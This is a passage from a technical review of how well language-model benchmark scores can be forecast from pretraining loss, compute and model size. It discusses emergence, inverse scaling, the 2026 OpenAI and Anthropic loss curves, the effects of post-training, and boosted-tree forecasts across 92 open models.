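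- Inverse: accuracy falls as the loss gets better.
- Nonmonotonic: accuracy changes direction, for example by rising and then falling.
- Noisy: accuracy tends to improve, but with a wide scatter.
- Trendless: accuracy has no clear relation to loss.
- Breakthrough: accuracy stays flat and then climbs steeply, in an S shape.

The 39% figure depends on a strict standard that counts breakthrough tasks as failures, although S-shaped formulas like the one Bhagia and colleagues used can fit these tasks if some of the models are already past the flat part of the curve. Lourie and colleagues also assigned the categories themselves, and another group might separate noisy tasks from predictable ones differently.

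All 46 plots come from one set of models, none with more than 6.9 billion parameters and many far smaller. A task with no trend among these models could still have one among larger models. The result is good evidence that irregular tasks, including well-known benchmarks, are common at small scale, but much weaker evidence of what share of benchmarks a developer could forecast for a large model.

Even the same task can follow different patterns in different experiments. Lourie and colleagues compared these results with 200 checkpoints from DataDecide, a set of models with between 20 million and 1 billion parameters that another group had trained on several web corpora. They used loss on C4 text for both sets. Ten tasks appeared in both, and they highlight three on which the trends differ:

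| Task | Models of Gadre and colleagues | DataDecide models |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Nonmonotonic | Clean, predictable trend |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | Visible trend | No trend |
| MMLU | Improves | Improves, but with a different shape and amount of noise |

The trend doesn't show on BoolQ because the DataDecide models cover too narrow a range of losses. The CommonsenseQA result is harder to explain because the two experiments differ in many ways, including the model design, the prompts, the number of solved examples and sometimes the answer format. Gadre and colleagues also used a version of CommonsenseQA with fewer answer options, which makes a random guess more likely to be right.

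Some irregular trends may just come from testing errors. For example, a better model can get a lower score if the answer labels are wrong. The testing software that Gadre and colleagues used for at least some of their experiments had wrong labels for Social IQa, so Lourie and colleagues left that task out of their analysis.

### The text used to measure loss

To compare models trained on different data, a forecaster has to measure their loss on the same text, and the choice of text can reverse the result. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, measuring loss first on C4 and then on a collection of code in 100 programming languages.

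On CoQA, which asks a series of questions about a passage, the RedPajama models did better than the C4 models at the same loss on C4, but worse at the same loss on code. On HellaSwag, both sets of models fell on one curve when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models did far better at the same loss on code.

The models' answers are the same in both comparisons. Only their positions along the loss axis change, as an invented example shows:

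| | Score on CoQA | Loss on C4 | Loss on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on C4 | 40% | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Model trained on RedPajama | 40% | 3.0 | 1.5 |

RedPajama looks like the better corpus when models are compared by their loss on C4, because the model trained on RedPajama reaches 40% accuracy at a higher loss. The ranking reverses for loss on code, where the model trained on C4 has the higher loss at 40% accuracy. RedPajama includes source code, so models trained on it presumably predict code well relative to their general ability.

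This matters less to a developer who trains every model on the same data, because changing the validation text then shifts all the models' losses in a similar way. It's a serious problem for anyone comparing models from different developers by their loss on one standard text.

### Emergence and inverse scaling

Researchers often call abilities that follow the breakthrough pattern "emergent". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines an ability as emergent when models score no better than chance up to a certain scale and well above chance beyond it.

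Schaeffer and two colleagues argued in 2023 that this suddenness might come from the metric. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If a model's chance of getting each token right rises from 60% to 70%, 80% and then 90%, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 0.6% to 2.8%, 11% and then 35%. A metric that gave credit for each token would show steady improvement.

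However, some jumps remain after a change of metric. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers and tested them on longer numbers than any in training. The models of each size differed only in their random seed. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, one where models mostly succeeded and one where they mostly failed. Larger models were more likely to be in the successful cluster. A developer who trains only one model of each size could therefore see a sudden jump even though the chance of success has risen gradually. The two clusters also appeared under a measure based on loss instead of accuracy.

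They found something similar on MMLU. They reset the final attention layer and the output layer of a Qwen model with 500 million parameters, using 80 different seeds, and then trained each copy further on a mix of news text and MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU questions in the mix, one group of copies scored close to zero because they didn't answer in the right format. Another group scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. The copies' losses also formed two clusters. This is weaker evidence than 80 models trained from scratch would be, and the two groups differ mainly in whether they learned the answer format.

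Chance also affects when a skill appears during training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. One test was to continue a repeated series of digits. The models acquired this skill abruptly and at different points in training. Some of the smaller models never acquired it, but all ten models with 160 million parameters did, as did all ten with 410 million.

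The jump came when some of the model's attention heads, the parts that select which earlier tokens to use, developed patterns suited to the task. Baherwani and colleagues copied these patterns from the checkpoint just after the jump into the one just before it, and this recovered most of the improvement. A single skill like this presumably has little effect on average loss, so two models could have nearly the same loss even if only one has the skill.

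Inverse scaling can be just as hard to see in a total score. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that models with up to 10 billion parameters consistently beat models with at least 70 billion on 115 of 1,485 benchmark problems, or 7.7%. The share was 11.3% on BoolQ, 9.7% on CommonsenseQA, and 4.3% on GSM8K. Picking problems after seeing the results will catch some chance reversals, so the true share may be lower.

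*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) finds a similar pattern in models that handle both images and text: total scores mostly rise with size while scores on some subtasks fall. In 87% of the affected cases, subtask accuracy went both up and down with size instead of falling steadily. A straight line fitted to two or three small models could easily predict the wrong direction of change on such a subtask.

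### Forecasting from past accuracy and individual tokens

Forecasters can also use information that average loss leaves out. Hu and colleagues built a neural network that predicts a partly trained model's accuracy at a chosen later point from its accuracy at each checkpoint so far, the amount of compute between checkpoints, and the probabilities that the latest checkpoint gives to 256,000 tokens of web text. One part of the network compresses these probabilities into a short list of numbers, and a small transformer combines the list with the past accuracies to make the prediction. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for logistic laws, the S-shaped formulas that convert loss to accuracy.

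Averaging losses over tokens removes differences between models that the separate token probabilities preserve. If one model has losses of 1 and 3 on two tokens and another has losses of 2 and 2, both average 2, but the first model is much better at predicting the first token.

Hu and colleagues trained the network on 144 DataDecide runs, which cover six model sizes and 24 training corpora. The comparison with the logistic laws is not quite equal, because the laws had the advantage of using the true later loss but did not use the run's own early scores, which are very useful for predicting its later ones.

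To find the source of the improvement, Hu and colleagues also trained a version of the network without any loss information. Switching from the logistic law to this version gave about 90% of the gain (roughly 1.4 points), and adding the individual token probabilities gave the rest (less than 0.2 points).

The 90% can't be attributed to past accuracies alone, because the network also has a more flexible form than the logistic law and was trained on thousands of accuracy curves. Hu and colleagues also tested an existing network for extending learning curves of any kind. It was given the same early accuracies but had not been trained on language models' curves, and it did only about as well as the logistic laws. Training on other language models' curves therefore seems to matter a lot.

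They conclude that average loss adds nothing useful to past accuracies. But the network predicted less accurately with average loss than without it on eight of ten standard benchmarks. On HellaSwag, for example, its error was 1.8 points with loss and 0.9 without. A good forecaster could ignore an unhelpful input, so the version with loss may have learned a relation between loss and accuracy that didn't carry over to new models. That would fit with how much the relation depends on training data.

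The network is useful for choosing between training runs, because it correctly picked which of two runs would end with the higher score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic laws. It also did no worse on 13 tasks that Hu and colleagues left out of its training. BoolQ remained difficult. The network's error there was 5.3 points, compared with 7.0 for always guessing the average score from the training runs.

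The network's main limitation is that it needs data from the first fifth of the training run, so it can help a developer decide whether to continue training but can't predict the score of a model that doesn't exist yet. Hu and colleagues also tested it only on tasks with a fixed set of answers, and forecasting may work differently when the model has to write its own answers.

### Better metrics and wider ranges

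Many irregular trends may, however, result from poor measurement. BoolQ's trend, for example, was visible among models with a wider range of losses. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) also finds that trends on HellaSwag are smoother when measured by the log probability of the answers than by accuracy.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that models of different sizes, trained with different methods for expanding a limited data set, all fell on one curve of average accuracy against validation loss. But this average covered five tasks, and Gadre and colleagues' results show that an average can be predictable even when accuracy on the individual tasks isn't.

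The strongest recent evidence for the optimistic view comes from van Adrichem and colleagues. They add hints to benchmark questions so that small models score above zero, which widens the usable range. Across several model families, they forecast the largest model's score on GSM8K, on problems from the AIME mathematics competition and on part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects. Hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In one case, an ordinary S-shaped curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted that the largest would score nearly 100% on AIME, but it scored 12%. The forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

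This method requires a correct worked solution to every problem. Only one of the five model families in the study, Delphi, was a true scaling ladder, trained on one data recipe, so the results for the other four are harder to interpret.

A better choice of text also improves predictions. Patel and colleagues ranked 18 reasoning models on six hard benchmarks. A ranking by loss on ordinary web text correlated only 0.36 with the actual ranking. A combination of their measures of how well each model predicts expert-written solutions had a correlation of 0.81 on benchmarks left out of the fit, but choosing the combination required the models' scores on other benchmarks.

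Better measurement helps, but it doesn't remove every problem. The log probability of the right answer is easy to forecast partly because it leaves out the wrong answers, which a forecaster has to account for to predict accuracy. Zhao and colleagues also still found clusters when they measured loss. When results cluster like this, a forecaster would have to predict both the chance that a run succeeds and the score of a successful run.

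Keeping the training data fixed removes another source of variation. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2025) compared over 6,000 checkpoints and found that changing the training corpus greatly changed the relation between validation loss and loss on benchmark answers. Changing the model size or optimiser settings had little effect, as did replacing the transformer with Mamba, a very different network design.

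In their 2026 study of small models, Lourie and colleagues build on this result and assume that models with the same training data and loss have the same capabilities. This assumption goes further than the evidence from Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who measured loss on the correct answers rather than accuracy. Their Mamba models followed the expected loss curve on ARC Challenge but never scored above chance.

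Models with equal loss on the same data can also differ in ways that appear only after further training. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models with 1 billion parameters that differ only in weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training. One model had a pretraining loss of 2.609, slightly better than two others, at 2.621 and 2.706. After fine-tuning, which is further training on a more specialised data set, those two did noticeably better than the first on reasoning tasks.

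## Pretraining loss and post-training in frontier models

The models that most people use have had a lot of training after pretraining, called post-training. Developers fine-tune them on examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and the training reinforces whatever led to successful attempts. Pretraining loss is a property of the base model, so it doesn't reflect any improvement from post-training. Even before post-training, models with equal loss can differ in accuracy for other reasons.

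Until late 2026, outsiders had difficulty studying this in the leading commercial models because the developers almost never published losses. OpenAI and Anthropic then both published losses within two weeks of each other.

### OpenAI's loss curve

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. If so, the quality of the predictor is the main thing to track. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, supports this with the losses of 13 of the company's models, going back to GPT-3.5, on held-out code from OpenAI's codebase.

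According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 (perplexities of 2.7 and 2.5). KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that Pachocki links GPT-3.5's loss to fluent conversation and the first ChatGPT. He links a loss of about 0.76 to a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If these are losses per token, a model in that range would give the actual next token a probability of about one half, on a geometric average.

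Pachocki matched most of these abilities to losses after the fact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who pointed out that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The forecast for the 0.68 to 0.70 range, "transformative", is too vague to score and doesn't predict a model's HumanEval result.

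The chart also can't show whether scale predicted the losses, because it plots them against dates. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, is struck by how well loss still correlates with perceived real-world performance, but would like to see the losses plotted against training compute. Guessing the compute is risky because people tend to overestimate it for Anthropic's models, according to a statement by company co-founder Sam McCandlish reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations each, and many took far less.

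### The break in early 2026

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's loss values, leaving out its unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

The second slope covers only about nine months of releases, so it rests on few models. The first slope averages two very different periods. The loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, then hardly changed. Mowshowitz notes that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The loss has therefore fallen much faster recently than in the flat period before, but the recent decline is less exceptional compared with the drop from GPT-3.5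 to GPT-4, which took a year at most.

Part of the flat stretch could come from the measurement. GPT-4o splits text into tokens with a different tokenizer than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If a new tokenizer needs fewer tokens for the same code, each token carries more information, and the loss per token rises even when the model predicts the code equally well. With 5% fewer tokens, a loss of 0.91 would become 0.96. This increase is much larger than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so an uncorrected switch could hide real progress. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but adds that OpenAI admits the held-out data set is small.

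Even if the break is real, it may not continue. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that the break fits what was publicly known about OpenAI. On this account, the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing power it had not yet exploited. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not claim that it is certain.

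These readings lead to very different extrapolations. The loss would take a little over five months to fall from 0.76 to 0.69 at 0.156 a year, but more than three years at 0.022 a year. If the models are making a one-off catch-up, the steep decline would eventually return to a slower rate, and a forecaster can't tell when from a straight line through the 2026 models.

### Equal loss before and after reinforcement learning

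Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling laws paper, replied to Pachocki with Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The curve runs from Claude 1, released in 2023, to three internal models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reports that loss dropped sharply for the November model, and that its capability score was clearly higher than that of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

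They don't always. A table in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report on Kaplan's post, pairs the losses of four OpenAI models with their scores on AECI, a capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained with RL to work through a problem at length before answering. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 answer directly. The matching losses suggest that o1 started from GPT-4o's base model or one very like it, yet o1 scored 15.5 points higher. A formula that converts loss to capability has to give the two models the same score, so it must be wrong by at least 7.75 points on one of them. It would also put GPT-4.5 above o3, when o3 in fact scored 12 points higher.

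GPT-4.5 gives a rough sense of how large the effect is. Its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score was 10 points higher. At that rate, a developer would have to reduce the loss to about 0.86 to match o1's score through better pretraining alone, and to about 0.84 to match o3's. Reaching 0.86 would have taken two years at OpenAI's average pace before 2026. This is only an illustration, because two models are too few to establish a reliable rate and GPT-4.5 also had its own post-training.

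Anthropic's models show the same thing on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the same scores for GPT-4o and o3 and attributes much of the gain to RL. That is probably right, but the comparison can't separate RL from the extra computation that a reasoning model uses while answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out that heavier RL, more computation while answering, and models that write out their reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other. None of these changes shows up in pretraining loss. Pachocki's post acknowledges this for written reasoning, which overfeed.news reports does not reduce a model's perplexity.

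The timing over several years also fits. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tracks the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. That score grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as it had in the two years before, and the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. OpenAI's loss was almost flat at the time, so a forecast based only on loss would have predicted a slowdown.

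But post-training doesn't help equally on every test. Epoch AI found no acceleration on an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code with only five attempts and no outside tools, possibly because RL training has not focused on such restricted conditions. If so, predicting a model's score would require knowing which tasks its RL covered as well as how much RL it received.

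Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The objections are to using it as a limit on development, and oaoage lists three: loss misses the gains from RL, developers can change the number through their training mix or the format of the evaluation, and a limit would push developers towards more RL, which may be riskier. The first two also matter for forecasting. Ivanov gives an extreme example of the second in a footnote in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text, but could otherwise be arbitrarily capable.

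### Why the two companies' curves can't be compared

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so the same model would get a different loss from each company. If an Anthropic model had a loss of 0.76, the same as OpenAI's, that would not mean the two models predict equally well.

oaoage reports that the slopes can still be compared. That holds only in a loose sense, because units affect slopes too. A loss in bits is 1.44 times the same loss in natural-log units, and it also falls 1.44 times as fast. The choice of text matters as well, since a model may be improving faster on code than on prose. Faisal speaks of comparing shapes, which is safer. One can ask whether both curves bend downwards in 2026, but not which company is ahead.

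To compare developers fairly, outsiders would have to run all the models on the same text themselves, which they can do only when the weights are public.

### Progress at a fixed loss

Ivanov did exactly that for 19 open reasoning models with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the loss of each model's base version on text written after all the models' training data ended, and normalised it so that tokenizers made no difference. The next step was to predict each finished model's ECI score from that loss and the release date:

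$$\mathrm{ECI} = a - bL + ct$$

L is the base model's loss and t is the release date in years. The date stands in for everything that improved over time without lowering the loss, above all post-training. The fitted value of c was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. If two developers start from base models with the same loss and one releases its finished model a year after the other, the formula predicts that the later model will score about 7 points higher.

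The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same era, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast as progress overall, with an interval of 35% to 75%. Leaving out the date would bias predictions as well as add random error. Newer models tend to have both lower loss and better post-training, so a formula with loss alone would attribute some of the gains from post-training to lower loss. It would then overestimate the gain from improving only the base model.

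With both inputs, R-squared was 0.90, which is a good fit. But it was measured on the 19 models used to make the formula, not on new ones, and ECI is an index over many benchmarks, which is usually easier to predict than a single test. Release date is also a crude proxy for post-training, since two models released on the same day may have had very different amounts of RL.

Ivanov's data help answer one objection to OpenAI's chart. Critics had said that loss on code might exaggerate recent progress, because newer models train on more code. Ivanov measured loss on web text, code and a mixed collection. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, and the main result hardly changed with the set used. The correlations were sometimes weaker for individual data sets, which matters because OpenAI's figures come from a single codebase. Ivanov is also unsure whether the 52% would hold for closed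 models.

### The best scores at a given compute

A developer fixes a compute budget before knowing what loss it will produce. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, therefore asked what score a model with a given amount of pretraining compute can reach after post-training. They used about 5,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models on the same tests that ran until March 2025, and evaluated over 2,000 more themselves. Many of these models were post-trained from the same base model as others in the set, so they have the same pretraining compute but can have very different scores.

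An average over such models would mix good post-training with bad. Zhang and colleagues instead estimated a boundary that 98% of models with a given compute do not exceed. They didn't use the highest score because every model family has outliers. The boundary is an S-shaped function of compute, C:

$$q(C) = y_0 + \frac{H}{1 + e^{-(a + \beta \log_{10} C)}}$$

Here y₀ is the lowest level and H is the height of the rise. Because β can't be negative, the boundary never falls as compute grows.

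Apart from some smoothing, the fitting method penalizes the curve by 0.98 times the distance to each model above it and 0.02 times the distance to each model below it. If 100 models have the same compute and two of them are above the curve, raising the curve by one point adds 98 × 0.02 = 1.96 to the penalty for the models below and removes 2 × 0.98 = 1.96 from the penalty for the two above. These changes cancel, so the method places the curve where 98% of the models are below it.

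The next table gives the boundary at 10²⁴ operations, which is enough to train a model with 13 billion parameters on about 13 trillion tokens:

| Benchmark | Task | Estimated boundary |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Follow instructions that a program can check | 82.8% |
| BBH | A mix of difficult reasoning tasks | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 56.3% |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest problems in a set of competition mathematics | 53.9% |
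| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning about short stories | 53.5% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 42.4% |

To test whether the boundaries hold over time, Zhang and colleagues sorted the leaderboard models into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the others each covering three months. They fitted the boundary to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, between 96% and 100% of the new models scored at or below the old boundary, close to the intended 98%.

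Coverage error is a weak test, because a boundary set far too high would cover every model and still have an error of only 2 points. The penalty used for fitting is stricter, because it also grows with the distance between the scores and the boundary. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the penalty on new models was 0.00493 for the S-shaped curve and 0.00623 for a boundary that was the same at every level of compute. Using compute therefore reduced the penalty by 21%, which is useful but modest. The test covered only amounts of compute found in both periods, so it checks whether the boundary holds over time but not whether it extends to larger models.

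Mathematics was the clearest exception. In the earliest comparison, more new models exceeded the boundary on MATH Level 5 than it was meant to allow, and the same was true to a lesser extent on IFEval. The old boundaries also mostly held for the additional models, released between April 2024 and March 2026, but again not on MATH Level 5, where the boundary rose mainly at high compute.

In a separate fit by parameter count and release date, the estimated boundary for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end on MATH Level 5, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Some of this increase presumably reflects compute, since newer models of the same size train on more tokens. But 94% is also far above the 53.9% in the table for a model that could well be the same size, because the table's estimate doesn't allow the boundary to change over time. A forecast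 of a mathematics score from compute therefore needs to specify a date.

Leaked test questions might explain part of the rise. Zhang and colleagues checked 90 models for unusually high scores on the 2025 AIME competition, given their scores on an older set of mathematics problems. They found a small increase after the AIME questions became public, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). This result doesn't establish whether leakage raised scores on MATH Level 5, whose problems were public long before any of these models existed.

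The gap between base models and the post-trained boundary also depends on the task. On MMLU-Pro, base models are close to the boundary, while on MATH Level 5 and IFEval they are far below it. Zhang and colleagues also found that base models with more compute often score lower than ones with less, whereas the boundary rises consistently with compute. They conclude that compute predicts a model's potential better than it predicts its raw score. Some of that regularity comes from the method, because an upper limit over many models is smoother than the scores of individual ones. A developer also can't use the boundary to predict how far below it a particular model will score.

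Liu and colleagues' study of 92 models included only base models, which avoids differences in post-training. Its forecasts are therefore likely to be a better guide to finished models' scores on knowledge tests such as MMLU than on mathematics tests such as GSM8K, where post-training can raise scores much more.

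## Forecasts from parameter and token counts across model families

Outsiders who want to forecast a model's scores often know little more than its parameter count and the number of tokens it was trained on. Before adding other features, Liu and colleagues measured how well these two numbers predict scores across models from many developers. Only scale varies in a ladder of small models, but two 7-billion-parameter models in their study can differ in training data, design and age.

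### The 92 models

The dataset covers most of the major open base models released between 2019 and 2024. These models have 11 million to 110 billion parameters, including embeddings, and all are dense decoder-only transformers. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, and a decoder-only model predicts each token from the ones before it.

Liu and colleagues left out non-transformer models and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. They also left out models with any fine-tuning or other post-training, and merged models, which combine the parameters of several others. They included only models with public parameter and token counts.

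Two models count as distinct only if they differ in architecture or training data. A model trained on deduplicated text (text with repeated documents removed) is therefore distinct from an otherwise identical model trained on the original text. Repeating a training run with a new random initialisation does not produce a distinct model.

The 92 models are spread unevenly across families and sizes. Seventeen come from Pythia, a suite that the research group EleutherAI built to study how models develop, and 11 come from Salesforce's CodeGen family. Liu and colleagues trained five small models themselves, each with 220 million parameters and a different share of code in its training data, from none to all. Only six models have more than 50 billion parameters, so an average error over the collection reflects small and medium-sized models much more than the largest ones.

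Liu and colleagues took scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard where they could, and ran the other tests themselves with the same settings. Because some models failed to load and computing time was limited, the four benchmarks with Brier scores cover 82 models and HumanEval covers 91. The twelve benchmarks yield thirteen forecasts because MMLU appears in both 0-shot and 5-shot versions. They dropped some arithmetic and mathematics tests on which few base models scored above zero.

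### Three ways to forecast without extra features

The crudest forecast ignores N and D and gives every new model the median score of the models in the training set. Its error shows how much scores vary on a benchmark, and it is 16.89 points on LAMBADA but only 3.72 on TruthfulQA.

The log-linear forecast uses both numbers, and in its usual form it is:

$$\hat{s} = a + b\log N + c\log D$$

With D fixed, each doubling of N adds the same number of points to the predicted score, whether from 100 million parameters to 200 million or from 35 billion to 70 billion. This fits GSM8K poorly, because small base models solve almost none of its problems and larger ones improve quickly. A straight line through such scores will be too high in some places and too low in others, and it can fall below zero.

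For their main scale-only predictor, Liu and colleagues used boosted decision trees, which don't assume any particular curve. They fitted the trees with a widely used program called XGBoost. Leaving aside some refinements, the method works like this:

1. Give every model in the training set the same starting forecast, such as the average score.
2. Subtract each model's forecast from its actual score to get the remaining error.
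3. Fit a small decision tree to these errors. The tree sorts models into groups by yes-or-no questions, such as whether N is above 10 billion, and gives each group its average error.
4. Multiply each group's average error by a small number called the learning rate, and add the result to the forecasts for that group.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with a new tree each time.

Suppose four models score 2, 4, 30 and 60, and only the last two have more than 10 billion parameters. The starting forecast for each model is their mean, 24, so the errors are −22, −20, 6 and 36. A tree splits the models at 10 billion parameters, and the average error is −21 for the two small models and 21 for the two large ones. With a learning rate of 0.1, the forecasts move to 21.9 and 26.1.

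After 50 rounds of this same split, the forecasts would be within about 0.1 points of the group averages, 3 and 45. With a learning rate of 0.01, they would still be nearly 13 points away. Other trees could split the two large models by token count and move their forecasts towards 30 and 60.

Boosted trees can follow a trend that stays flat and then rises, or one that falls and then recovers, but they can't extrapolate. The forecast stops changing above the highest split on parameter count, so a model with 500 billion parameters would get the same forecast as one with 110 billion trained on the same number of tokens. Liu and colleagues say their method is meant for filling in between existing models, roughly from 10 million to 100 billion parameters and from 50 billion to 3 trillion tokens. It estimates the typical score of a model of a given size among models like those already released,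 rather than the score of the next, larger model.

*How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023) had already used general machine learning instead of a power law to predict scores on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. Its inputs were scale and other details of each experiment.

Liu and colleagues tested the forecasts with threefold cross-validation. They divided the models into three groups, fitted the trees to two groups (about 61 models) and forecast the scores of the third (about 31). They repeated this so that each group was the test group once.

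Choosing the trees' settings by their error on the test group would make the forecasts look better than they are, so Liu and colleagues chose them with another cross-validation inside each training set. They compared 18 combinations of maximum depth (2, 3 or 5 levels of questions), learning rate (0.01, 0.1 or 0.3) and number of trees (50 or 100). They used the best combination to forecast the test group, and repeated the whole procedure with 50 random seeds. This protects against tuning to the test group, but a test model's close relatives may still be in the training set, which makes the task easier than forecasting a new family.

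### How far N and D go on each benchmark

Liu and colleagues fitted the Kaplan formula to the scores on each benchmark before fitting any trees. The table gives the R-squared of that fit for eight of the thirteen forecasts, along with the mean absolute errors of the other three methods. Errors on ANLI and LogiQA2 are in Brier score points multiplied by 100, and the rest are in percentage points.

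| Benchmark | R-squared, Kaplan formula | Error, median | Error, log-linear | Error, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.85 | 15.65 | 11.03 | 6.04 |
| HellaSwag | 0.80 | 12.26 | 4.29 | 3.93 |
| MMLU, 5-shot | 0.80 | 12.25 | 8.39 | 3.97 |
| ANLI | 0.61 | 9.48 | 5.95 | 6.18 |
| HumanEval | 0.61 | 11.79 | 8.61 | 8.08 |
| LAMBADA | 0.55 | 16.89 | 9.60 | 9.51 |
| LogiQA2 | 0.50 | 12.62 | 8.77 | 4.74 |
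| TruthfulQA | 0.29 | 3.72 | 3.40 | 2.75 |

The other R-squared values are 0.82 for ARC Challenge, 0.80 for Winogrande, 0.74 for 0-shot MMLU, 0.70 for MathQA and 0.41 for XNLI. Liu and colleagues mention no held-out models for these fits, so the values probably measure how closely the curves fit existing scores rather than how well they forecast new ones.

TruthfulQA has the lowest R-squared in the table but also the smallest errors, because the models' scores on it differ so little. Its scores also seem to fall and then recover as scale grows, a U-shape that the Kaplan formula can't fit. GSM8K has the highest R-squared, but the trees' predictions are still off by 6 points on average because its scores are much more spread out.

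Dividing each error by the error of the median makes the comparison between tasks fairer. Trees that use only N and D remove 68% of the median's error on HellaSwag and 5-shot MMLU, 61% on GSM8K and 44% on LAMBADA, but only 31% on HumanEval and 26% on TruthfulQA. Size and token count therefore predict a model's HellaSwag score decently and its coding ability much less well. Liu and colleagues point out that HumanEval has more outliers than other tasks, which isn't surprising because the collection mixes general models with ones built for code.

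### The same two numbers in a different function

Replacing the log-linear fit with boosted trees reduces the error on GSM8K from 11.03 to 6.04 points, although both methods use only N and D. The relative reductions are similar on 5-shot MMLU (53%) and LogiQA2 (46%). Weak models score near zero on GSM8K and near chance on MMLU, so the trend starts flat and then rises, which a log-linear function can't reproduce. On HellaSwag, where scores rise steadily even among small models, the trees reduce the error by less than half a point.

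Adding the selected non-scale features lowers the trees' error on GSM8K further, to 5.10 points. This is 5.93 points below the error of the log-linear fit, but 84% of that difference comes from switching from the log-linear function to trees, so crediting all of it to the features would overstate their contribution. Liu and colleagues avoid this mistake in their main comparison by using trees for both predictors.

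A more flexible function doesn't always help. On ANLI the log-linear fit does slightly better than the trees, with an error of 5.95 against 6.18. The gap is only a little larger than the trees' 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 0.19, but it shows that flexibility can hurt accuracy when there are only about 55 models to learn from. On LAMBADA both methods have an error of about 9.5 points. Predicting the median gives an error of 16.89, so the scores vary a great deal, and much of that variation evidently comes from something other than N and D. The extra features also reduce the error most on LAMBADA.

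However, the log-linear column may be unreliable. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues repeat their comparison using LightGBM, another program for boosted trees. Eleven of the thirteen errors listed there for LightGBM with only N and D are identical to the log-linear errors. Two such different methods are very unlikely to agree that closely, so one of the columns probably has the wrong label.

The mistake is more likely to be in the appendix. Liu and colleagues say that the two programs gave very similar results, and with all features included they did (5.78 points for LightGBM and 5.10 for XGBoost on GSM8K). If the main table is wrong instead, the 5-point gap on GSM8K is between two versions of boosted trees and would be weak evidence about the shape of the function.

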